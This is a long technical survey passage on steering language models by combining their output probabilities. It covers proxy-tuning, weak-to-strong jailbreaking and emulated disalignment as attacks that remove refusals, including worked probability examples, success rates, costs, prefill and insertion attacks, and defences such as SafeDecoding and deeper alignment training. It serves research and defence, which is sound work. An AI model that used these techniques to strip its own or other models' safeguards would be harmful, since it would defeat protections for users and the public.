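Mitchell and colleagues extended the formula from toxicity and sentiment, which are fairly simple properties of text, to everything a chat model learns after pretraining. They called the method emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) independently developed much the same method in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and called it proxy-tuning. Both groups used Llama 2, which Meta published in base and chat versions at several sizes. The 7-billion-parameter chat model served as the expert, the 7-billion base model as the anti-expert and the 70-billion base model as the model to steer.

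The table gives the proxy-tuning results in per cent. For toxic continuations, lower is better.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B base, steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

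On average across these tests and a multiple-choice one, steering closed 88% of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat model. It closed only about half the gap on arithmetic, but on open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, the steered model did better than Meta's. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct training damages.

The small chat model alone provided much of the improvement. The large model added 9 percentage points in arithmetic and about 5 in following instructions. In programming, it often added nothing. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model as the expert, the steered 70-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% on a set of data-science problems, compared with 53.6% for the expert alone.

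To find out which abilities come from each stage of training, Mitchell and colleagues combined large base models with small-scale tuning and small base models with large-scale tuning, using Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. A larger base model mainly improved factual accuracy, whereas larger-scale tuning mainly improved helpfulness. Steering a large base model with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from using a large tuned model instead of a small one. GPT-4, which checked the facts, agreed with human checkers only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but it was right in 77% of the 30 disagreements the team examined.

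They also trained one small expert for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and mixed the two signals in different proportions as the model generated text. This gave a smooth range from helpful but more harmful answers to safer but less helpful ones. Using the same small pairs on a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off across the range, without further training the large model.

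Running three models doesn't have to be slow. The small tuned model and the steered large model produce the same token most of the time, so the small model can propose several tokens and the other two models can check them all at once. This made generation about two and a half times as fast without changing the output.

The formula also works on newer models. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which had no reasoning training. The average score on six tests of mathematics, science and coding rose by 21.5% relative to the unsteered model, closing 30% of the gap to a version of the large model fully trained for reasoning. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same difference to models that reason about images.

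On GPT-3.5, a closed model, Liu, Han and colleagues could steer only a single token, because the API returned only the top five logprobs and always started a new reply instead of continuing an unfinished one. They therefore tested only multiple-choice questions about recent news, where that token was the answer. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small expert scored only 37.2% by itself. The researchers urged developers to share output probabilities so that outsiders could customise proprietary models in this way. The same probabilities would help someone trying to remove a model's refusals.

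### The same formula with an unsafe small model

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned the method into an attack in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, first posted in January 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In their version of the formula, the large model is aligned. The anti-expert is a small aligned model, usually from the same family, and the expert is a copy of that small model that the attacker has fine-tuned to stop refusing.

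Suppose that, at the start of its answer to a harmful request, the large model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 for the small aligned model, and 0.05 and 0.95 for its unsafe copy. The formula multiplies the large model's probability of refusing by about 0.05 and its probability of complying by 47.5. After rescaling, the large model complies with probability 0.90. The two small models differ most in the opening tokens, where the refusal usually occurs, so they have little influence on most of the large model's answer.

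The threat model assumes an attacker who has the large model's weights and runs it on their own hardware. The attack uses the large model's next-token probabilities and changes neither its weights nor the prompt. The attacker does not have to search for a wording that gets past the model's refusals.

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models from what they count as three organisations: two sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama), Baichuan2 and InternLM. They steered each one with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. The test sets were AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, which contains 100 questions. The table shows the attack success rates before and after steering.

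| Target | AdvBench before | AdvBench after | MaliciousInstruct before | MaliciousInstruct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 82% | 100% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The attack also succeeded when the team added a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) to the Llama 2 models. On 200 questions translated into French, the attack raised the success rate on Llama 2 13B from 38% to 95%.

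### What a 99% success rate measures

These success rates count any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. By that standard, three of the five models were already answering most of the harmful requests before the attack, so only the Llama 2 results show the attack overcoming strong refusals. Volkov (2024) points out in *Badllama 3* that a model that replies to every request with gibberish can also have a high attack success rate.

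Another attack in the same experiments tries many sampling settings for each request, without changing the logits, and keeps the most harmful answer. Against Llama 2 70B, varying the temperature in this way succeeded on 99% of MaliciousInstruct, almost the same as weak-to-strong steering. But GPT-4 rated those answers only 2.49 on average on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.22 for the steered ones. The harmfulness scores are therefore better evidence for weak-to-strong steering than the success rates are. Steering also raised the scores of the three models that had seldom refused. Baichuan2's average on AdvBench, for example, went from 2.39 to 4.21.

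The scores also support the claim that the attack draws on the large model's own abilities. On AdvBench, GPT-4 gave the unsafe 7-billion-parameter Llama model an average score of 3.47, the steered 13-billion model 3.84 and the steered 70-billion model 4.07. The other model families showed the same pattern. The large models' wording overlapped only moderately with the small model's, so they were not simply copying it.

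Size may not explain the whole increase, because a larger *w* also made the answers more harmful. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that an answer would be more useful to a criminal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate scores of 4 and 5 with excerpts from two answers, both of which discuss tax fraud in general terms. Two human raters assessed each of 100 answers from the steered 13-billion-parameter model. They agreed with the phrase matching about which attacks had succeeded, but their harmfulness ratings correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.47.

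Mitchell and colleagues found that large base models mainly contribute factual accuracy. This suggests that a steered large model could give more accurate harmful advice than a small one, but the attack experiments did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The results may also depend on the target model, since the attack did much worse in a later comparison that used smaller models (*JULI*; Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025).

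### Cost and limits

For a 70-billion-parameter target, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the attack adds about 20% more computation, because it runs two small models for every token and each has a tenth of the target's parameters. They base the estimate on parameter counts rather than on timing the attack. The same count for a 13-billion-parameter target gives more than 100%, so the attack adds relatively little computation only when the target is much larger than the two small models. The attacker also needs enough memory for all three models.

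Smaller pairs add less computation but work less well. With 1.3-billion-parameter models cut down from Llama 2 7B, the estimated overhead for the 70-billion-parameter target fell to 3.7%, and the success rate on AdvBench fell to 74.0%.

Like GenARM, the formula requires models that share a vocabulary. This was a restriction in early 2024, but researchers have since found ways around it for benign uses. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. A small Qwen model could then raise the mathematics scores of large models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG by as much as 25.9 percentage points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the problem by combining predictions about bytes, the units in which computers store text. It used a pair of OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B. A developer therefore cannot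 rely on an unusual vocabulary for protection.

The need for access to probabilities restricts the attack more. As with ARGS, the attacker must have them at every step and control the token from which the model continues. Zhao and colleagues tested no closed models, and describe an attack on one as theoretically feasible but unverified.

The five main targets all date from 2023. The team also tested one newer model, Llama 3 70B, and reported a success rate above 95% on MaliciousInstruct. This result suggests that the weakness lasted into the next generation of Llama, but it provides little evidence about the open models of 2026.

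### A new capability or a cheaper route?

Zhao and colleagues present the attack as a way to avoid the expense of fine-tuning a large model, but other researchers had already shown that this expense was small. Three months earlier, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, October 2023) showed that fine-tuning could remove the refusals from the same 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The altered model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions, and its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall.

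By July 2024 the price had dropped further, and Volkov could do the same to Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. Each answer from the modified model costs about the same as one from the original. Weak-to-strong steering adds a fifth to the cost of every answer from a model of that size, and the attacker still has to fine-tune the small model first.

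On Llama 2 13B, steering worked slightly better for the attacker than fine-tuning the model itself. Its success rate on AdvBench was 99.4%, against 93.7% for fine-tuning, and a separate reward model rated the steered answers slightly more harmful. For Vicuna, the fine-tuned model's answers to the same test were slightly more harmful than the steered ones. Zhao and colleagues did not publish this comparison for the 70-billion-parameter model, where steering would save the most training.

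For someone who already has the weights, the attack is mostly another way to do what fine-tuning does, and it often takes no fewer resources. But one small pair can steer several larger models, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama pair did, and the attacker can change the steering strength for each request. The attack could also help with models that the attacker can run but that are too large for them to fine-tune. Because it never changes the large model's weights, a defence that only made those weights harder to fine-tune would not stop it.

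The argument that steering adds a new capability is stronger when the weights are private. A developer can refuse to fine-tune a closed model on harmful examples, or not offer fine-tuning at all, but if the API returns enough probabilities, users can apply the effect of such training without access to the weights. The GPT-3 experiment had already shown this for toxicity in 2021.

The attack also depends on having an unsafe small model. Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the fine-tuned small model with an ordinary base model, which would spare the attacker any training. The success rate on AdvBench fell to 39.8% for Llama 2 13B and 35.7% for Llama 2 70B.

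## Reversing safety training by comparing a model with its base version

Weak-to-strong steering depends on a small model trained to stop refusing. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that needs no such model. It compares a base model with the aligned model a developer made from it, and steers the base model away from what safety training taught. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety training "may backfire", because the safer the aligned model is, the more an attacker can gain by reversing that training. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading computational linguistics conference.

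### The reward in a pair of models

In the ideal case, an aligned model is its base model with the probability of each answer reweighted according to the reward used in training, so anyone who can compare the two models can recover that reward. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's, up to a scale factor and a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. Researchers call this an implicit reward because it involves no separate reward model.

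Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4, while its aligned version complies with probability 0.02 and refuses with probability 0.98. The natural logarithm of the aligned model's probability divided by the base model's is −3.4 for complying and 0.9 for refusing, so refusing scores 4.3 points higher than complying.

Zhou and colleagues minimise this reward by using a negative steering weight, which imitates the result of retraining the base model to seek low rewards. The reward depends only on the two models' probabilities, so software can calculate it during generation, without training or a dataset.

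Developers can also use the same comparison for a benign purpose, to find a good strength for alignment training without retraining at every candidate value. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) blends the two models' logits using an adjustable coefficient. Zero gives the original model, one gives the aligned model, and values above one exaggerate the alignment. In the paper's example, at zero a model explained how to make a fake credit card, at one it warned against doing so, and at ten it became incoherent. Emulated disalignment sets the same coefficient below zero. Blending roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer, so *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the blend.

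Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether the implicit reward still measures safety. They used it to score answers to harmful questions from Anthropic's preference data, and the safe answers consistently got higher rewards than the harmful ones.

The implicit reward may still be a crude measure. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and ordinary reward models on the same data and found that the implicit ones depended more on the specific tokens in an answer. The implicit models were less reliable on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Reversing such a reward may partly favour words that aligned models avoid, whether or not those words make an answer more dangerous.

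Safety training usually teaches helpfulness too, so the reversed reward also penalises some of what makes a chat model useful. Weak-to-strong steering largely avoids this because its small unsafe model has learned to answer harmful requests rather than to behave like the opposite of an assistant.

### Tests on four pairs of models

The main experiments used four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 1 with Vicuna, Llama 2 with its chat version, Mistral with its instruction-tuned version, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, though without safety guidelines, so it is not a base model in the usual sense.

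Zhou and colleagues drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions from each of three datasets: Anthropic's preference data, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test set. They evaluated the answers with two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool, which takes only the answer as input, and Meta's Llama Guard, which also takes the question.

The team compared emulated disalignment with three simpler methods. The first gave the base model a system prompt telling it to be malicious, and the second did the same with the aligned model. The third contrasted the base model under a malicious prompt with the same model under a benign one. Emulated disalignment also used the malicious prompt for its base model, so the first column of the table shows what that model produced without any steering. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers across all the questions and both classifiers.

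| Pair | Base, malicious prompt | Aligned, malicious prompt | Base contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 / Vicuna | 19.5 | 5.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 / Llama 2 Chat | 21.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral / Mistral Instruct | 15.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca / Beaver | 27.4 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The paper's abstract says the attack doubles the harmfulness of the base models. That is accurate for Alpaca, but the other three rates rose by 64% to 76%.

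Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 comparisons, which covered every combination of four model pairs, three datasets, two kinds of question and two classifiers. All five exceptions were among the 12 comparisons that used harmful questions and OpenAI's classifier.

Steering too strongly made the attack less effective, as it does with ordinary reward guidance. Beyond a certain strength, the text became repetitive and eventually meaningless, and the share of harmful responses fell. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

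### What the attack adds to the base model

Someone who can carry out this attack already has the base model, and safety training on the aligned version does not make the base model safer. The risk from the attack should therefore be measured by how much more harm an attacker can do with both models than with the base model alone.

For Llama 2, the average harmful rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, with a larger increase on harmless questions (from 10.6% to 28.3%) than on harmful ones (from 32.1% to 45.8%). Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious prompt tends to produce a few harmful words early on, even after a harmless question, and the models then continue from those words as though the question itself had been harmful.

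The published samples suggest that much of this harm is abusive language. A question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving produced a tirade against Americans. A question about abandoned buildings, which the dataset classes as harmful, produced racist rambling from the steered model and ordinary information from the three simpler methods. Such answers would be a serious failure in a public chatbot, but they would not help someone commit a crime. The harmful rate doesn't separate abusive answers from ones that would.

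Better prompting can also replace the attack. When Zhou and colleagues put five examples of harmful answers in the base model's prompt, it answered harmfully as often as emulated disalignment did without examples. This comparison slightly understates the attack's contribution, because the examples came from an earlier run of the attack. Adding examples also made emulated disalignment more harmful, so the second model still had an effect.

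In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted five base models with examples they had written themselves, without using any aligned model. They asked the models 240 questions on subjects such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. The prompted Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.20, compared with 3.70 for a chat version that the team had fine-tuned on harmful examples.

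That average is a poor measure of danger because an answer that avoids the question can still score highly for clarity and accuracy. The separate ratings are more informative. The base model scored 4.22 for relevance and 3.30 for detail, while the fine-tuned chat model scored 3.14 and 2.28. A few examples in the prompt were enough to get detailed harmful answers from a base model, although GPT-4's ratings do not show that the information was correct.

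However, *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base models it tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training had strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. Reversal may therefore add more when the base model often refuses.

### Does stronger safety training leave more to reverse?

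To test their claim about backfiring, Zhou and colleagues trained models that differed only in how strongly they had learned from the same data. They first trained a starting model on both the accepted and the rejected answers in Anthropic's preference data. From it they made seven aligned versions, each giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty than the one before. They also trained seven versions directly to be harmful. They then reversed each aligned version during decoding and scored the safety of all the answers with a reward model trained on the same preference data.

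For all but the most strongly aligned models, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful it became when reversed. These reversed models were even more harmful than models trained directly for harm, which is surprising because the method is meant only to imitate such training. When the most strongly aligned models were reversed, their answers were too short to do much harm, and direct training was far more effective. The team suspects that token-by-token steering is too crude for these models.

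The result is weaker evidence for backfiring than it first appears. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove that if models are ideally trained on the same reward at different strengths, each is a blend of the original model and any one of the aligned models. Doubling the training strength doubles the implicit reward, but an attacker with the weaker model could get the same effect by doubling the steering weight. In theory, then, stronger training on the same reward gives a fixed steering weight a larger effect but doesn't let the attacker reach any behavior they couldn't reach before.

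More seriously, better safety data might teach a model to recognise more kinds of harm, which would give an attacker a more precise reward to reverse. The synthetic experiment could not test this because every version learned from the same data.

In one comparison between real models, extra safety training made almost no difference to the attack. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could combine base and aligned models from different pairs. Meta had optimised Llama 2 Chat specifically for safety, whereas Vicuna mostly learned to imitate ChatGPT. Steering the Llama 2 base model away from Llama 2 Chat gave a harmful rate of 42.2%, and steering it away from Vicuna gave 41.3%. All the combinations used the same steering strength, which may not have suited them equally.

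### Results on newer models

Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, ran emulated disalignment on three newer model pairs to produce harmful answers as negative examples for safety training. They tested it on four sets of harmful requests with four automatic judges, including StrongREJECT, which is designed to measure whether a jailbreak really worked. The table gives the average percentage of answers judged harmful.

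| Aligned model | Unmodified, all judges | Attack, all judges | Unmodified, StrongREJECT | Attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 48.7 | 1.2 | 57.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 31.4 | 7.3 | 36.2 |

The attack clearly still worked on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. On Mistral it barely changed the overall average, and as measured by StrongREJECT, the unmodified aligned model gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the attacked one. Chae and colleagues also found that the attack tended to produce truncated or ungrammatical text, which made it less useful as training data. They compared the attacked models with the unmodified aligned models, but not with prompted base models, so their results don't show how much harm the attack added to what the newer base models would already do.

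*The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) describes a related method that contrasts a single model's behaviour under different instructions. The method could weaken refusals in seven newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, or strengthen them when its sign was reversed.

### Is publishing both versions the real exposure?

Emulated disalignment needs the base and aligned models' full probability distributions over a shared vocabulary, so it mainly threatens open-weight models. Zhou and colleagues left closed models to future work, and asked whether the five log-probabilities per token that GPT-4 then returned would be enough. They conclude that developers should reconsider open access even to aligned models. Since the attack also needs the base model, a developer could instead publish only the aligned version.

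Withholding the base model would remove the easiest source of a matching pair, but it would not reliably prevent the attack. As the mixed pairs showed, the two models can come from different releases. An attacker may also be able to approximate the missing base model. OpenAI published gpt-oss only in aligned form. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, produced an approximate base version of the smaller model within two weeks. Training took four days. The result answered requests that OpenAI's version refuses, though it sometimes still behaved like a chatbot. Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's probabilities "with some error", not its original weights.

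Someone who has retrained a model to answer harmful requests, or who can get those answers by giving an official base model a few examples, has little need to reverse safety training. Most of the risk therefore comes from access to the base model or to weights that an attacker can retrain. Publishing the aligned version alongside the base model adds a smaller risk, which the available tests measure poorly.

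Wang, Chen and colleagues argue for keeping base models open despite the misuse they demonstrated, because companies adapt these models for their own products and researchers need them to develop better alignment methods.

Pairs of models are useful for safety testing too. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training, so that rare side effects show up in a small number of samples. The researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it unrelated questions. It gave a harmful answer to a question about a troubled marriage roughly once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised this to one in 30. The method can reveal that a problem exists, but not how often users would encounter it.

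Outside auditors can make this comparison only if they have both versions or a substitute for the missing one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a similar method on 56 models that researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to them. The method also worked when the reference was a model prompted to behave safely instead of the base model.

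## Why refusals give way early, and attempts to make them last

Weak-to-strong steering and the safety training it defeats both act mainly on the opening tokens of an answer. Researchers who compared models with and without that training found large differences in the first few tokens and much smaller ones later. Several teams have since tried to make refusals last longer, some by changing the model's weights and others by changing the software that picks its tokens.

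### Where safety training changes the probabilities

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, collected harmful answers to the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. At each position in those answers, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of an aligned model and its base model, given the same preceding text. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was far higher in the first few tokens than in later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as its base model would, a pattern the team calls shallow safety alignment.

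Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Llama 2 chat models with the unsafe copy used in their attack. The divergence between the safe and unsafe models, averaged over 500 samples, fell as the answer grew longer. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap increased with length. The tokens of a harmful answer were therefore already near the top of the safe model's ranking.

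Falling divergence is not conclusive by itself, because text often becomes more predictable as it goes on, and two models may agree only because few continuations make sense. Qi and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a second experiment. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so they gave base models similar opening words. When answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training can get most of its results by making the apology likely.

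Safety training also does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it isn't penalized for what it would write there.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why training favours early tokens. When a model trains on an example answer, each token's logit gets a push proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model can finish a refusal almost perfectly once it has started, the later tokens get very little push and nearly all the training happens on the first few. The paper proves this for supervised training and DPO, assuming that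 the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. Real models meet this assumption only loosely. In the paper's measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum.

Whether a model refuses depends on the early part of its answer, not just the first token. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) restored a model's internal signal of harm during prefill attacks. Restoring it over the first half of the answer brought back refusals as effectively as restoring it throughout, while restoring it only at the first token did little.

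### Why a small early change goes so far

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.01 and, once it has started, continues to the end with probability 0.9. It then gives a full harmful answer 0.9% of the time. Making it certain to continue would raise this only to 1%. Adding 4.6 to the logit for complying at the start would make complying and refusing about equally likely there, and raise the rate of full harmful answers to about 45%.

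Repeated sampling can work without any steering, by the same arithmetic. If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts is about 60%.

Prefilling starts the model's answer with a harmful opening that it would be unlikely to generate itself. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced a harmful completion 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Fine-tuning also acts mainly on the opening. Training the same model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed most.

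An attack can also succeed after a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a model's refusal and had the model continue. More than 75% of these attempts succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. Like prefill, this attack requires control over the text of the model's answer, which anyone running open weights has.

### Training a model to recover

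The most direct remedy is to train on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer begins with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these and on harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. GCG is an attack that searches for text to add to the request.

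| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison of answers to ordinary instructions. On HEx-PHI, the protection was strongest against prefill, which the training examples closely resembled. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. The tests did not include steering with a pair of small models. Deeper refusals should make such steering harder, because the small models differ mainly at the start of an answer but would have to keep overriding the large one after that.

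Later tests found that the protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received this training and had it continue harmful answers from their first 500 tokens. It returned to a refusal in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with fewer than 2% for the ordinary version. But 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. A developer who adapted the model for an innocent purpose could remove the protection without noticing.

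Lyu and colleagues extended the training to harmful passages inserted in the middle of refusals. For each example, they tried 32 insertion points, selected the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table compares the resulting attack success rates (%) on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Further training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
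|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Recovery from harmful insertions | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Training on insertions nearly eliminated the insertion attack and worked about as well as the older method against prefill. Both methods trained on 50-token harmful passages, and prefills twice that long still succeeded about one time in five. Training on insertions also cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% on another set of harmful requests, which suggests that the model learned more than how to resist one kind of attack.

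Changing the order of the training data may also make refusals last further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression was 2.7 times that of standard DPO. The models also resisted prefill attacks better.

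### Protecting the opening, or pushing harmful answers down

A developer who cannot make refusals deeper can try to keep the shallow ones intact. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that limits how far the probabilities of the first five tokens can move from those of the aligned model. As the probability of a training token rises above its original value, the method reduces that token's effect on the training update. The probabilities of later tokens can change much more freely, so the model can still learn a new task.

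Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 88.9% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 81.6% for Gemma 1.1 7B. With the restriction, the rates were 4.6% and 1.9%. The restriction also reduced accidental damage. Fine-tuning Llama on summaries of conversations raised its harmful rate to 23.4% without the restriction and 3.2% with it. Llama learned to summarise almost as well with the restriction (50.1 against 51.7 on a measure of word overlap), but its accuracy in mathematics dropped more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost nothing on either task.

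This training method protects a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company controls how the model is trained. Someone who has downloaded the weights would use ordinary fine-tuning instead. The method also doesn't protect against prefill or steering, because it preserves a shallow refusal without extending it to later tokens.

Zhao and colleagues tried gradient ascent as a simple defence against their own attack. It lowers the probability of example answers, whereas normal training raises it. They applied 100 steps to Llama 2 13B Chat using 200 harmful answers. The model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell only slightly, from 32.2% to 31.5% with one worked example in the prompt and from 35.0% to 34.9% with three.

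The defence cut the success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings by 20 to 40 percentage points, but cut that of weak-to-strong steering by only 5 to 10 points, from about 99%. One likely reason is that the defence changes only the large model. The adjustment computed from the attacker's two small models stays the same, and the attacker can increase the steering weight to offset the defence's remaining effect.

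### Defences in the decoder

Other defences change how software picks tokens and leave the main model's weights alone. SafeDecoding, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, introduced, uses a difference between models to strengthen refusals. The developer asks the model 36 harmful questions, keeps the answers that refuse, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. This copy is the expert. For the first two tokens of every answer, the software considers only tokens that rank highly in both models and scores them by the rule

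new probability ∝ original probability + α × (expert's probability − original probability)

This formula adds probabilities rather than the logits used in weak-to-strong steering. When α is 1, it gives the expert's probabilities, and higher values exaggerate the difference between the expert and the original model. After a harmless question, both models are usually likely to answer, so the formula changes little. From the third token on, the original model generates the text alone.

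The table shows attack success rates in per cent. All four attacks rewrite the request or add text to it.

| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | 88 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| DeepInception | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Answers took 7% longer to generate on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. On MT-Bench, which grades ordinary conversations out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07.

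The success rates make the defence look somewhat better than it is, because any answer that contains a refusal phrase counts as safe. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied anyway, as one might expect from a defence that acts on only two tokens. However, GPT-4's separate harmfulness ratings support the main result. For AutoDAN on Vicuna, the average rating fell from 4.92 to 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5.

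Any-Depth Alignment checks for harm throughout the answer. Chat software puts a fixed marker before each of the model's turns, and because refusals normally follow that marker, the model has learned to assess harm there. At regular intervals, Zhang and colleagues insert the marker into a separate copy of the unfinished answer and let the model write up to 20 tokens. If it refuses, the software stops the real answer. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker, without generating any text.

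After 500 harmful tokens, the first version restored refusals in 79% to 94% of cases on Gemma 2 9B, and the second in at least 99.7%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate safety model took nearly half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The classifier still worked after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, which suggests that such fine-tuning removes the refusal but not the model's recognition of harm. A user may still see some harmful text before the software stops the answer.

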